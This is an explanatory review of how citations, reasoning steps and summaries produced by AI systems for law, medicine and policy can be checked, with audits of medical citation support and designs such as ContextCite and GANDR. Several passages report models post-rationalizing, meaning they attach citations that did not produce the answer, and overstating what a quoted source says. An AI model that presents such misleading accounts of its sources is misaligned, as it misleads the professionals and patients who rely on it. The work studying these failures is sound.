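# Citations, reasoning steps and summaries in AI answers for law, medicine and policy: what can be checked

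## What cited, step-by-step and summary answers are, and what checking them means

Lawyers, doctors and public officials use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to look up rules, suggest diagnoses and condense long documents. Most of these systems rest on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. A language model can produce fluent but false statements, including invented court cases. Researchers call this hallucination. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, describe such outputs as plausible, even convincing, but incorrect. Professional use is still growing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% within a year.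 In another survey Williams cites, more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool.

Three kinds of output are common in this work, and vendors tend to present all three as a form of transparency.

A source-linked output attaches citations, links or quotations from outside documents to its statements. For example, a housing lawyer asks a research tool how long a tenant has to appeal against an eviction order, and the tool answers "21 days" with a link to a section of a statute. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a document collection and the model then answers from the passages found. One example in policy is AVA-AI, which answers from a collection of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) reports that over 2,200 professionals have used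 it.

A step-by-step answer shows a sequence of reasoning steps. For example, a doctor describes a patient with sudden breathlessness and one swollen calf, two weeks after knee surgery. The system replies that surgery raises the risk of blood clots, that the swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, that the breathlessness suggests part of the clot has reached the lung, and that the doctor should therefore consider a pulmonary embolism.

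A summary answer is a shorter text made from longer material for a particular reader. For example, if a ministry receives 4,000 responses to a plan to close rural post offices, an official might read in a one-page summary that most respondents accept the plan and that the most common worry is travel time.

Liao and Vaughan define transparency as enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of a system, including how to use or control its outputs. They add that the field has no agreed definition. Under their definition, a link or a list of steps adds little transparency unless someone can use it, and most readers first want to use it to check whether the answer is good.

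### Four questions about one answer

A checker first breaks an answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. The checker may then ask whether each claim is correct and whether the cited passage, read by itself, establishes it (support). The checker may also ask whether the displayed source or steps actually produced the answer (faithfulness), and whether the answer omits anything in the source that would change the reader's decision (completeness).

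One of these can easily hold without the others. Suppose the statute does give the tenant 21 days, but the next subsection lets a court extend the limit for illness. An outdated government leaflet gives 28 days. The tenant asks on day 3 in every row except the last.

| The answer and its origin | Correct | Supported | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days", drawn from and citing a page about shop leases, which happen to have the same limit | yes | no | yes | yes |
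| "28 days", drawn from and citing the old leaflet, the only document the search found | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "21 days", citing the statute, though the model had the figure from its training and attached the statute afterwards | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "21 days", drawn from and citing the statute, for a tenant who asks on day 25 after a long hospital stay | yes | yes | yes | no |

The shop-lease page is a misrepresented source, meaning a real document cited for something it does not establish. A fabricated citation is easier to deal with because, as Karnatak and colleagues point out, a lawyer can reject an invented case once they find that it does not exist. If a case is real but wrongly applied, the lawyer has to read it and work out whether the passage states the court's ruling or only a remark that does not bind later courts, whether the case is still good law, and whether it matches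 the claim.

Some claims have no citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer, "three months", came with citations on the word "novel" and on the book's title, but none on the three months. Citation coverage, the share of claims that have any citation, can be fairly high even when the claim that matters has none.

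Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to see, because a faithful and an unfaithful answer can be identical on the page. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever retrieved document happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Their formal definition of a faithful citation has three conditions: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. It is cleaner to keep the word for the causal condition alone, since otherwise there is no way to describe the first row of the table, where the model really did use the page it cited and the page still fails to support the claim. (Other authors use "faithfulness" for support, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

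To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from cited answers by Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They added each phrase to another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a retrieved document that the first answer had not cited.

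Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on much smaller models. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead. In the baseline model, this happened for 9% to 15% of cited claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The difference between these rates and the earlier study's 57% may reflect the model or the scoring, since the earlier study counted only reruns in which the original phrase reappeared. Neither study's rates can be applied to a commercial legal or medical tool. The tests do establish that an answer can be right and its citation well formed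 without the citation showing where the answer came from.

Omissions are harder to check. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling authority that the draft never mentions. A reader can check a quotation against the record, but nothing in the output points to a missing authority, and Williams concludes that the only way to find omissions is to redo the work that the tool was meant to do. That is slightly too strong, since an experienced lawyer may notice at once, from their own knowledge, that a leading case is absent. Omissions also occur in practice. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists incomplete output alongside hallucination among the failures that a public defenders' office found when it tried out language models. With a summary, the missing material is at least available. The official can open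 the 4,000 responses and look for the disability groups' objections, but this requires the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

### Verification cost and over-reliance

Verification cost is the time and skill a reader needs to check a claim, and it climbs as the check goes deeper. In the model set out in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early checking picks up conspicuous errors, while deeper checking means redoing the calculation, comparing outside sources or consulting an expert. Let C_w be the cost of doing a task by hand, C_a the cost of using the AI, C_v(s) the cost of checking with effort s, p_a the chance that the AI is right, and φ(s) the chance that a check of effort s catches an error. Handing the task to the AI then costs, on average:

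C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

The last term is the time spent redoing work the check rejects. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the AI takes almost no time and is right 80% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors. Redoing rejected work then takes about 11 minutes per task on average, so the AI saves time only if the check takes less than about 49 minutes. After the check, 2% of answers are still wrong.

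Whether legal work falls on the right side of that line is disputed. Yuvaraj doubts it in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He hypothesises in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency will meet a correspondingly greater cost of verification. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that his argument rests on no new empirical evidence. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to confident claims of savings. In the formula, the result depends on how C_v compares with C_w, which will differ between a statutory deadline and a survey of case law.

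Readers short of time check only a sample of claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model how much a passed partial check reveals about a whole document. They find that its value falls as the document grows and is especially fragile when errors are few. For example, checking five claims at random finds a single false claim half the time in a ten-claim summary, but only one time in eight in a forty-claim summary.

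Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. It can happen even when people have the means to check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants with fact-checking tools accepted a chatbot's answers unchecked, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had just told them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers one account of why, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. In its five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where following the explanation took far less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when a correct answer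 paid more.

### When an explanation helps a decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld count an explanation as helpful only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

In the maze example, if the AI answers only "yes, there is a way out", the person can trust the answer, and the pair does no better than the AI alone, or ignore it and solve the maze without help. If the AI draws the path on the maze, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the correct answers, and spend effort only on the rest. Even a poor tool can then help. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, together they are right 82% of the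 time.

Most explanations do not work like the drawn path. A system that wrongly labels a film review as positive may highlight the phrases that led to that label, and those phrases may well be positive, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find that the critic hated the film. The same form of explanation does settle a question about Einstein's birthplace if the highlighted sentence states it and comes from a trusted source.

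Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score produced it without any explanation. This is weaker evidence than a prediction tested in advance, because the studies' results were already published when Fok and Weld sorted them. Most of the 24 also concerned highlighted words or weighted features rather than citations.

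By this argument, linking answers to sources is most useful in professional work when the source is short and authoritative, and less useful when reading it takes legal or medical judgement. A failed check also doesn't prove the answer wrong. If a citation doesn't support a deadline of "21 days", the deadline may still be correct, and the reader has to research it.

The argument also makes faithfulness less important. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it allows verification. If the statute gives 21 days, the lawyer need not care how the model arrived at that figure. Wallat and colleagues disagree for law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking support is difficult, so readers need some reason to trust the process. The two positions are closer than they seem, because faithfulness matters more when readers can check less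 directly. It also matters a great deal to anyone judging the tool as a whole, which Fok and Weld expressly exclude from their claim.

Most experiments also measure over-reliance by outcomes, so a recorded case does not by itself show that the reader was careless. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is plainly sensible, but if the person does so on the rare occasion when it is wrong, the experimenter records over-reliance.

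### Who may want to check

Liao and Vaughan list the groups with an interest in transparency: model developers, the businesses and application builders who use the models, end-users, people affected by the outputs, and regulators and auditors. Each group wants information for a purpose, and Liao and Vaughan would judge any form of transparency by whether it serves that purpose.

Professional users, such as the housing lawyer or the doctor, need to settle one claim in a few minutes. The law firm, hospital or ministry that supervises them needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes over hundreds of cases and whether staff notice. The tenant, the patient or the villager who wrote to the ministry wants to know whether the output got their own circumstances right, but may never see that output. A court or an opposing party sees the filed document without the exchange that led to it, though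 the opposing party at least has a motive to look for authority that the other side left out. A regulator wants to know whether a product performs as its seller claims. Developers need faithfulness most, because they cannot fix a fault if the displayed steps hide its cause. The information each of them can get depends on law, contract and professional rules.

The work of checking is spread unevenly across this list, and Liao and Vaughan warn that transparency can shift burdens onto users who lack the training to understand what they receive. Williams finds this happening in New York. Where a judge adopts the court system's model rule, a litigant without a lawyer who uses AI must review and certify a filing on the same terms as an attorney, while guidance calls for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts posted on Reddit,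 a discussion site, by people who had used AI for legal problems. Most do not mention checking the AI's answers, though some of the writers may have checked without mentioning it. Among those who described a check, common methods were asking a second model or asking other Reddit users about the advice.

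## How the three kinds of output are produced, and what each guarantees

A nurse asks an AI system what the blood pressure target should be for a 50-year-old man with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. The American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on high blood pressure gives a target of below 130/80 mm Hg. The system can give that figure with a citation, after a series of reasoning steps, or in a summary of the guideline.

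### From search to citation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a source-linked system for answering questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Their software splits each guideline into sections based on its table of contents. One model converts the figures and tables into text, and another writes a summary of about 250 characters for each section. For each question, a model uses the summaries to pick the sections most likely to contain the answer, one to three for a focused question and up to six for a broad one.

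More conventional search tools rank sections by the words they share with the question, or convert the question and the sections into lists of numbers and rank by closeness. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 222 questions, each written from one known section. The model they chose returned about four sections per question, which included the known section 91.9% of the time. The top five sections from the keyword search included it 72.5% of the time, and the top five from the number-based search 79.7%. These rates are somewhat too low, since another section may answer a question equally well. Still, for about one question in twelve, the answering model does not receive the section that the question came from.

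The answering model receives the question and the chosen sections, each under an identifier. It is instructed to write two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a marker containing a section's identifier and a short quotation from that section. If the sections contain no answer, the model should reply that it found no guidance. The interface can show a small number in place of each marker. The nurse reads that the target is below 130/80, clicks the number and sees the guideline's words: "The overarching blood pressure treatment goal is <130/80 mm Hg for all adults."

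All of this depends on the model following its instructions. On the target for patients with kidney disease, the small model GLM-4.7-Flash gave the figure without a citation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited the figure but added an uncited sentence about how strong the evidence was. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations in a row at the end, so the reader has to guess which quotation goes with which sentence. Its citation coverage therefore depends on the counting rule. It covered 50% of its claims if a citation counts only for the claim just before it, and 86% if a citation can count for the five claims before it.

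Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used this method to repair incomplete citations. When a quotation covered only part of a claim, a second model searched the sections for a passage that stated the rest. For Claude Opus 5, it found one for 316 of 345 such claims. The nurse can use such a citation to confirm the claim, but not to learn where the claim came from. Zhang and colleagues were therefore deliberately doing the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues tested for.

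### Checking that the quoted words exist

A model that types out a quotation may alter it, so Zhang and colleagues used software to compare every quotation with the cited section, character by character. The software ignores differences in capitals, spacing and dashes. It also accepts an ellipsis if the fragments on either side occur in the section in the same order. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

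The comparison takes little computation and requires no medical judgement, but it can miss misleading or incorrect quotations. The ellipsis rule, as stated, doesn't limit how much text a quotation may skip, so a model could leave out the words "except in pregnancy". Ellipses were rare, however. GPT-4.1-mini used them most, in 7% of its citations. The software also checks quotations from tables against GPT-4o's transcriptions, so if GPT-4o had misread 130 as 150, a quotation with the wrong figure would pass.

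In a stricter design, software copies the quoted text instead of the model. The developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern, under the name Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, shows how a commercial programming interface does this. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The model writes its references in a fixed format, and software converts each one into a location and the text found there. The location is a range of characters in a plain text file, a range of pages in a PDF, or a numbered block if the developer has divided the document by hand.

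An earlier version of Anthropic's page states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", so the system cannot cite a guideline that does not exist as long as the hospital supplied genuine ones. The current page opens with the broader promise that the feature returns "the exact passages that support each claim", but the mechanism it describes does not guarantee this.

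Suppose the answer tells the nurse that the man's target is below 130/80 and that he should reach it within three months, and cites the sentence about all adults. The quotation is genuine and the pointer is valid, but the sentence doesn't mention three months. A person or another model has to compare the claim with the quotation to notice this. Zhang and colleagues used a model as the judge and found that many quotations that had passed the character check supported only part of their claim. Even a fully supported claim may be wrong, because the guideline may be out of date.

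The interface also does not guarantee that every field extracted from a document will have a value or a citation, so Anthropic tells developers to check for both. It cannot cite images, or scanned pages whose text software cannot extract. A developer can also give the model a title and background notes, which the model reads but cannot cite. If the hospital's note says that its kidney unit uses a stricter target, that target could affect the answer without any link to the note.

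### Finding out which passages mattered

A valid pointer also doesn't show that the cited sentence influenced the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures that influence by removing sentences from the context. It distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support it.

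The method starts from a finished statement, such as "his target is below 130/80". Software removes a random set of sentences from the supplied text, on average half of them, and reads off how probable the model now finds exactly the same statement. It repeats this a few dozen times with different random sets. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it is out, and let f(v) be the resulting probability of the statement. ContextCite then fits a simple formula to the results:

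log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. If the probability of the statement is 90% when a sentence is present and 20% when it is missing, that sentence gets a weight of roughly 3.6. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This reduces the number of reruns needed. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

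A simpler test would remove one sentence at a time, but it needs a rerun for every sentence and could mislead. If the guideline states the target twice, removing either sentence alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear irrelevant. Random removal takes out both sentences in about a quarter of the reruns, so it may reveal their joint effect.

If all the weights are near zero, the model probably learned the figure in training, and a citation to the guideline would be unfaithful. If the model misread a sentence about patients on dialysis, that sentence gets a high weight even though it does not support the answer, and the nurse would know where the mistake began. A search for supporting passages might return nothing in that case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of attribution together because they hypothesize that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the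 passages that caused it do not support it.

The scores are estimates. The main tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on encyclopedia questions and news summaries. The method also requires many reruns and access to the model's probabilities, so it suits a developer or an auditor better than a nurse who needs a quick answer.

### Reasoning steps, raw and displayed

The simplest way to get reasoning steps is to ask for them. A model told to think step by step might write that the man is an adult with confirmed high blood pressure, that he also has kidney disease, that the guideline sets one goal for all adults, and that his target is therefore below 130/80. Developers also train models to reason at length without being asked, largely by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in correct answers.

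Reasoning steps are ordinary generated text. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that in OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models, special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and software sends the two to different places. The model writes the steps first, and each new word depends on the words before it, so the steps can influence the answer. But the answer doesn't have to follow from them, and training that rewards correct answers doesn't require the steps to be true.

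Users of the main commercial models do not see the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from June 2026 that covers models up to GPT-5.5, states that the company does not expose it. The response includes a summary only if the developer requests one. Anthropic's documentation from July 2026 says that the displayed thinking is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary, which many Claude models omit by default. According to an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a different model from the one the user queried writes that summary. The same page cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarising, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety.

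So a nurse who opens the "thinking" panel of such a product is reading a summary, with all the weaknesses of summaries. If the model considered the man's age and wrongly dismissed it, the panel may not mention it. According to Anthropic's page, summarising preserves the key ideas, but outside readers can't test this without the raw text. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can see more. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how the gpt-oss models put their raw reasoning in a separate channel, which the hospital could store and inspect. According to the guide, OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

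### Formats borrowed from the professions

Law students learn to set out an argument as issue, rule, application and conclusion. In a variant called CREAC, the writer states the conclusion, gives the rule, explains it, applies it to the facts, and repeats the conclusion. A CREAC answer for the nurse would open with the target, cite the guideline's goal, explain whom it covers, apply it to a 50-year-old with kidney disease, and restate the target.

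*From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that professional readers need this kind of justification more than a record of how the model reached its answer. Legal theorists similarly distinguish discovering an answer from defending it. The paper's prompt controls only how the model presents its answer, so the justification is not meant to be a faithful record of the model's internal deliberation.

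They tested the idea on four modest-sized models with yes/no questions from law, medicine and finance. On average, the models were right 83.9% of the time with the conclusion-first format, 78.6% when told to think step by step, and 80.9% when they gave no explanation. Results were much weaker on questions about hearsay, the legal rule against certain second-hand evidence, where no method did better than 54.5%. When the researchers removed the instructions on structure, average accuracy fell to 51%, and accuracy on the financial task fell to 35%. The 35% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the scoring may have failed to find the answer in some replies. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the format's gain came from better answers and how much from answers that were easier to score.

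A tidy format also has a cost, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge: it may make a wrong answer more convincing.

### GANDR: a drafter and a separate critic

The same group then built a legal system that checks content as well as format. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model called the Drafter a legal question and eight retrieved passages. The Drafter writes a CREAC memo and must end every claim in the explanation and application sections with a citation. A simple program checks that the memo has all five parts.

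A second copy of the model, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the finished memo. It does not see the Drafter's reasoning, so it must judge the text alone, as a human reader would, and cannot simply agree with an argument it has already followed. The Critic splits the explanation and application into single claims, compares each with its cited passage, and labels it supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. In the nurse's case, it should label the claim about three months unsupported, or the whole sentence partly supported. The two copies are not fully independent, because they share any biases from their training.

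GANDR gave strictly correct answers to 70.8% of 185 legal questions. An answer counted as strictly correct if another AI model judged its outcome right and every citation led to one of the eight passages, whether or not the passages supported its claims. A single model using the same format and a checklist for reviewing its own work scored 59.5%, and a model with neither scored 38.4%. With three other underlying models, GANDR's lead over the single model shrank to between 3 and 7 percentage points.

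The Critic did not produce this lead. GANDR releases a memo as soon as the program finds all five parts in order, regardless of the Critic's verdicts. The first draft passed this check in 98.6% of 925 runs. In the other 13, the system used up its rewrites and returned the memo marked as failed. When the researchers held back any memo in which fewer than 95% of claims passed the audit, the system rewrote almost everything and strict accuracy dropped to 48.1%. Qian and colleagues therefore do not credit the audit with any gain in accuracy. Part of the lead may come from dropping the self-checking list from the prompt.

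The Critic gives the lawyer a list of claims to look at first. Two legally trained annotators, both collaborators on the project, labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts and agreed on 131. Of the claims the Critic had flagged, 80% were weak, and it had flagged 88% of the weak claims in the sample. The 88% overstates how many weak claims it would catch in a memo where it passed most claims, because the sample contained equal numbers of each of its four labels. The published rates imply that 11 of the 35 claims it had passed as supported were weak. At those rates, if the Critic passed 80 claims in a memo and flagged 20, it would catch 16 weak claims and miss about 25. That estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, but a lawyer would be unwise to skip the claims the Critic has passed.

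Some true claims also have no passage to cite. In one published example, a memo stated that a contract did not cover ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The Critic marked the claim unsupported because the clause was about something else. No single clause could establish the claim, because it is about what the whole contract omits.

### Summaries, chunks and links

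An extractive summary consists of sentences that software copies from the source. A generated summary consists of new sentences, and is what a language model normally writes when asked to summarise. If the nurse asks for the guideline's advice on kidney disease in five lines, an extractive tool returns five sentences from the guideline. She can be sure that the guideline contains them, but a copied sentence can still mislead if the tool leaves out an exception in the next sentence. A generated summary can combine the target, the choice of drug and the follow-up in one readable sentence, but it can get any of them wrong.

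Long documents often do not fit into the model's input, or the model handles them poorly. Software then cuts the text into chunks and has the model summarise each one, then summarise the summaries. Anything the first summaries leave out is also missing from the final one. A rule and its exception may also fall into different chunks, so that no single step includes both.

In the search stage of Zhang and colleagues' system, a model selects sections using only chunk summaries of this kind. Their section on hypertensive emergencies is about 5,400 characters long, and its summary is two sentences. If the summary of a section on kidney disease left out the blood pressure target, the model might pass over that section, and the nurse, who never sees the summaries, would get a properly cited answer from another section.

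Links from phrases to passages make a generated summary easier to check. Anthropic describes an interface that returns its response in pieces, some only a few words long, each of which can carry its own citations. It does this for summaries as well as for answers to questions. A nurse could click on "below 130/80" and land on one sentence of the guideline. ContextCite also works on any phrase the user selects, but it returns the passages that influenced the phrase, whether or not they support it.

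All of these links start from words in the summary, so they cannot lead to what the summary left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from the source as well as the answer. The tool, made for researchers who ask questions about scientific papers, uses a model to list each paper's claims, paragraph by paragraph. It then splits the AI's answer into claims and matches the two lists. The reader sees which claims in the answer have no match in the papers and which claims in the papers are missing from the answer.

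A list of missing claims comes closest to a completeness check among these designs. It depends on a model extracting and matching the claims correctly. The list will also be long for any useful summary, because a summary is meant to leave most things out. The reader still has to decide which omissions would change the decision.

### What each form guarantees

The table assumes that the software works as designed and that the supplied documents are genuine.

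| Form | Support | Correctness | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-linked answer | Not guaranteed. Software can guarantee that the quoted words stand at the cited place, but someone must judge whether they establish the claim. | Not guaranteed. The source may be wrong or out of date. | Not guaranteed. Removing passages, as in ContextCite, gives an estimate of which ones mattered. | Not guaranteed. The search may miss the passage that matters. |
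| Step-by-step answer | Not guaranteed. Steps need not cite anything. A format such as GANDR's demands citations, and its Critic flags some weak ones. | Not guaranteed. Orderly steps can end in a wrong answer. | Not guaranteed. Commercial products usually show at most a summary of the steps. | Not guaranteed. The steps may skip a fact or an exception. |
| Summary | An extractive summary guarantees that its sentences are in the source, though they may mislead out of context. A generated summary guarantees nothing, but links make it easier to check. | Not guaranteed. A summary can repeat the source's errors, and a generated one can add its own. | An extractive summary guarantees that its words came from the source. A generated one does not. | Not guaranteed. Matching in both directions, as in PaperTrail, lists possible omissions. |

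## Audits of citations in medical answers

No design guarantees that a cited passage supports its claim, so researchers measure how often it does. Published failure rates for medical answers range from zero to 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what studies count as a failure.

### What the audits count

Suppose the nurse asks a broader question about treating high blood pressure and gets an answer with ten claims and twelve quotations. Nine of the claims have at least one quotation. Software finds eleven of the quotations in the guideline, but the model altered the twelfth. That was the only quotation for its claim, so eight claims still have a genuine one. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides that the quotations fully establish four of these eight claims and partly establish three, and that the quotation for the last one is about something else.

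| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | claims with any citation ÷ all claims | 9/10 = 90% |
| Verbatim compliance | quotations that software finds in the cited section ÷ all quotations | 11/12 = 92% |
| Full support | claims that genuine quotations establish completely ÷ claims with a genuine quotation | 4/8 = 50% |
| Full or partial support | claims that genuine quotations establish at least in part ÷ claims with a genuine quotation | 7/8 = 88% |
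| Citation precision | citations that support their claim ÷ all citations | 9/12 = 75%, if nine of the twelve do |
| Citation recall | claims that their citations establish completely ÷ all claims | 4/10 = 40% |

A vendor could truthfully report 92% or 40% for the same answer.

Studies also use different names for these measures. *MedCite* (2025), a framework for adding citations to medical answers and grading them, reports precision and recall. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that investigate patient records, reports "claim-level precision", the share of all claims that are supported, including claims with no usable citation in the total. This is a form of recall as the table defines it. *CliniCARE-Bench* also requires the evidence to concern the right patient at the right time, so a genuine potassium result from last year's admission does not support a claim about this week's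 result.

### Genuine quotations that establish part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues ran these checks in sequence on fourteen models, using their 222 questions on four heart and diabetes guidelines. Their main measure is citation recall, with the added requirement that the quotations be genuine. The last column below also counts claims repaired by their search for missing passages. All figures are percentages of all the claims a model made.

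| Model | Genuine quotation | Full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Many claims from the two small models at the bottom fail at an early stage because citations are missing or quotations are altered. Almost none of Claude Opus 5's claims fail at that stage, but its quotations fully support only 37.1% of its claims. They partly support nearly all the rest.

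In one example, Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation includes the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Zhang and colleagues count each sentence as one claim, so the missing detail makes the whole sentence only partly supported.

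A nurse who wants to confirm the 12 weeks has to open the guideline. Opus 5's figure rises to 85.1% because, for most claims of this kind, the search found the missing detail in the sections the model had read. The 37.1% measures how often she can confirm a claim from the quotation alone. It is weak evidence about how often the claims are false, because a claim can fail this test even when the guideline states the missing detail a paragraph away.

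Sentence length explains part of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. About half of Opus 5's cited sentences had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and a long sentence has more details to support. But there was still a gap among sentences under 25 words, where the quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's sentences and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The instructions also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues had first asked for a short quotation. When they asked instead for one that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could make the same change to its own tool at almost no cost, although the quotations would be about a quarter longer.

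The 85.1% figure is probably slightly too high. The model searched only for text that confirmed a claim, so it could have missed a passage that contradicted it. The same model also decided whether the text it found was sufficient, and software then checked only that the words were genuine.

Ninety-eight of Opus 5's 658 claims remained without full support. Thirteen had never had a genuine quotation, two had quotations that supported none of the claim, and 29 contained a detail the search didn't find. The other 54, about 8% of all its claims, are more worrying. The judge found that 40 made a recommendation stronger than the quoted text, nine applied it to a wider group of patients, and five turned an association into a cause. The nurse loses some time over a missing starting date, but if the answer has "must" where the guideline has "should", she could skim the quotation and still come away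 with the wrong advice.

### The model judge and the synthetic questions

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was given only the question, the claim and its quotations. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% and the other on 89%, and they agreed with each other on 91%. Whenever a researcher disagreed with the judge, the researcher rated the claim as better supported. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partly supported, one researcher rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5 throughout, the model's 37.1% should be about 45%. This correction is rough because it rests on 30 cases from a mixture of models.

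Other judges gave different scores but ranked the models similarly. Grok 4.3 found full support for 30% of Opus 5's cited claims, compared with 38% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 39% for GPT-5-mini. All three judges ranked GPT-5-mini first and Kimi K3 last. Repeating the whole test also changed the scores. Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% in three runs, and the published headline figure is the lowest of these. Hospitals should not choose between models based on differences of a few points.

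GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from 74 guideline subsections. For each subsection, it wrote a factual question, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions. One approved all of them and the other asked for wording changes in five. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, but a real nurse may ask about a drug that the guidelines don't cover. Zhang and colleagues accept that this makes the test close to a best case.

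*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with real research papers. Three models read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. They had to say whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both, and quote the abstract as evidence. The quotations were genuine in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, depending on the model, but a model judge found that they supported only 48.0% to 78.8% of the labels that came with evidence. Long sentences cannot explain this gap, because each answer was a single label.

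When Windisch and colleagues kept only the supported labels, their accuracy score rose, but more trials had no label. In that task, at least, a failed support check was a sign that the label might be wrong.

### SourceCheckup and the counting of whole responses

The usual baseline is an earlier audit by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It presented SourceCheckup, which takes the web sources a model cites when answering a medical question and has another model judge whether they support the answer's statements. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit's finding as 50% to 90% of responses being "unsupported by their cited sources". Zhang and colleagues more carefully say that half or more of the responses were not fully supported.

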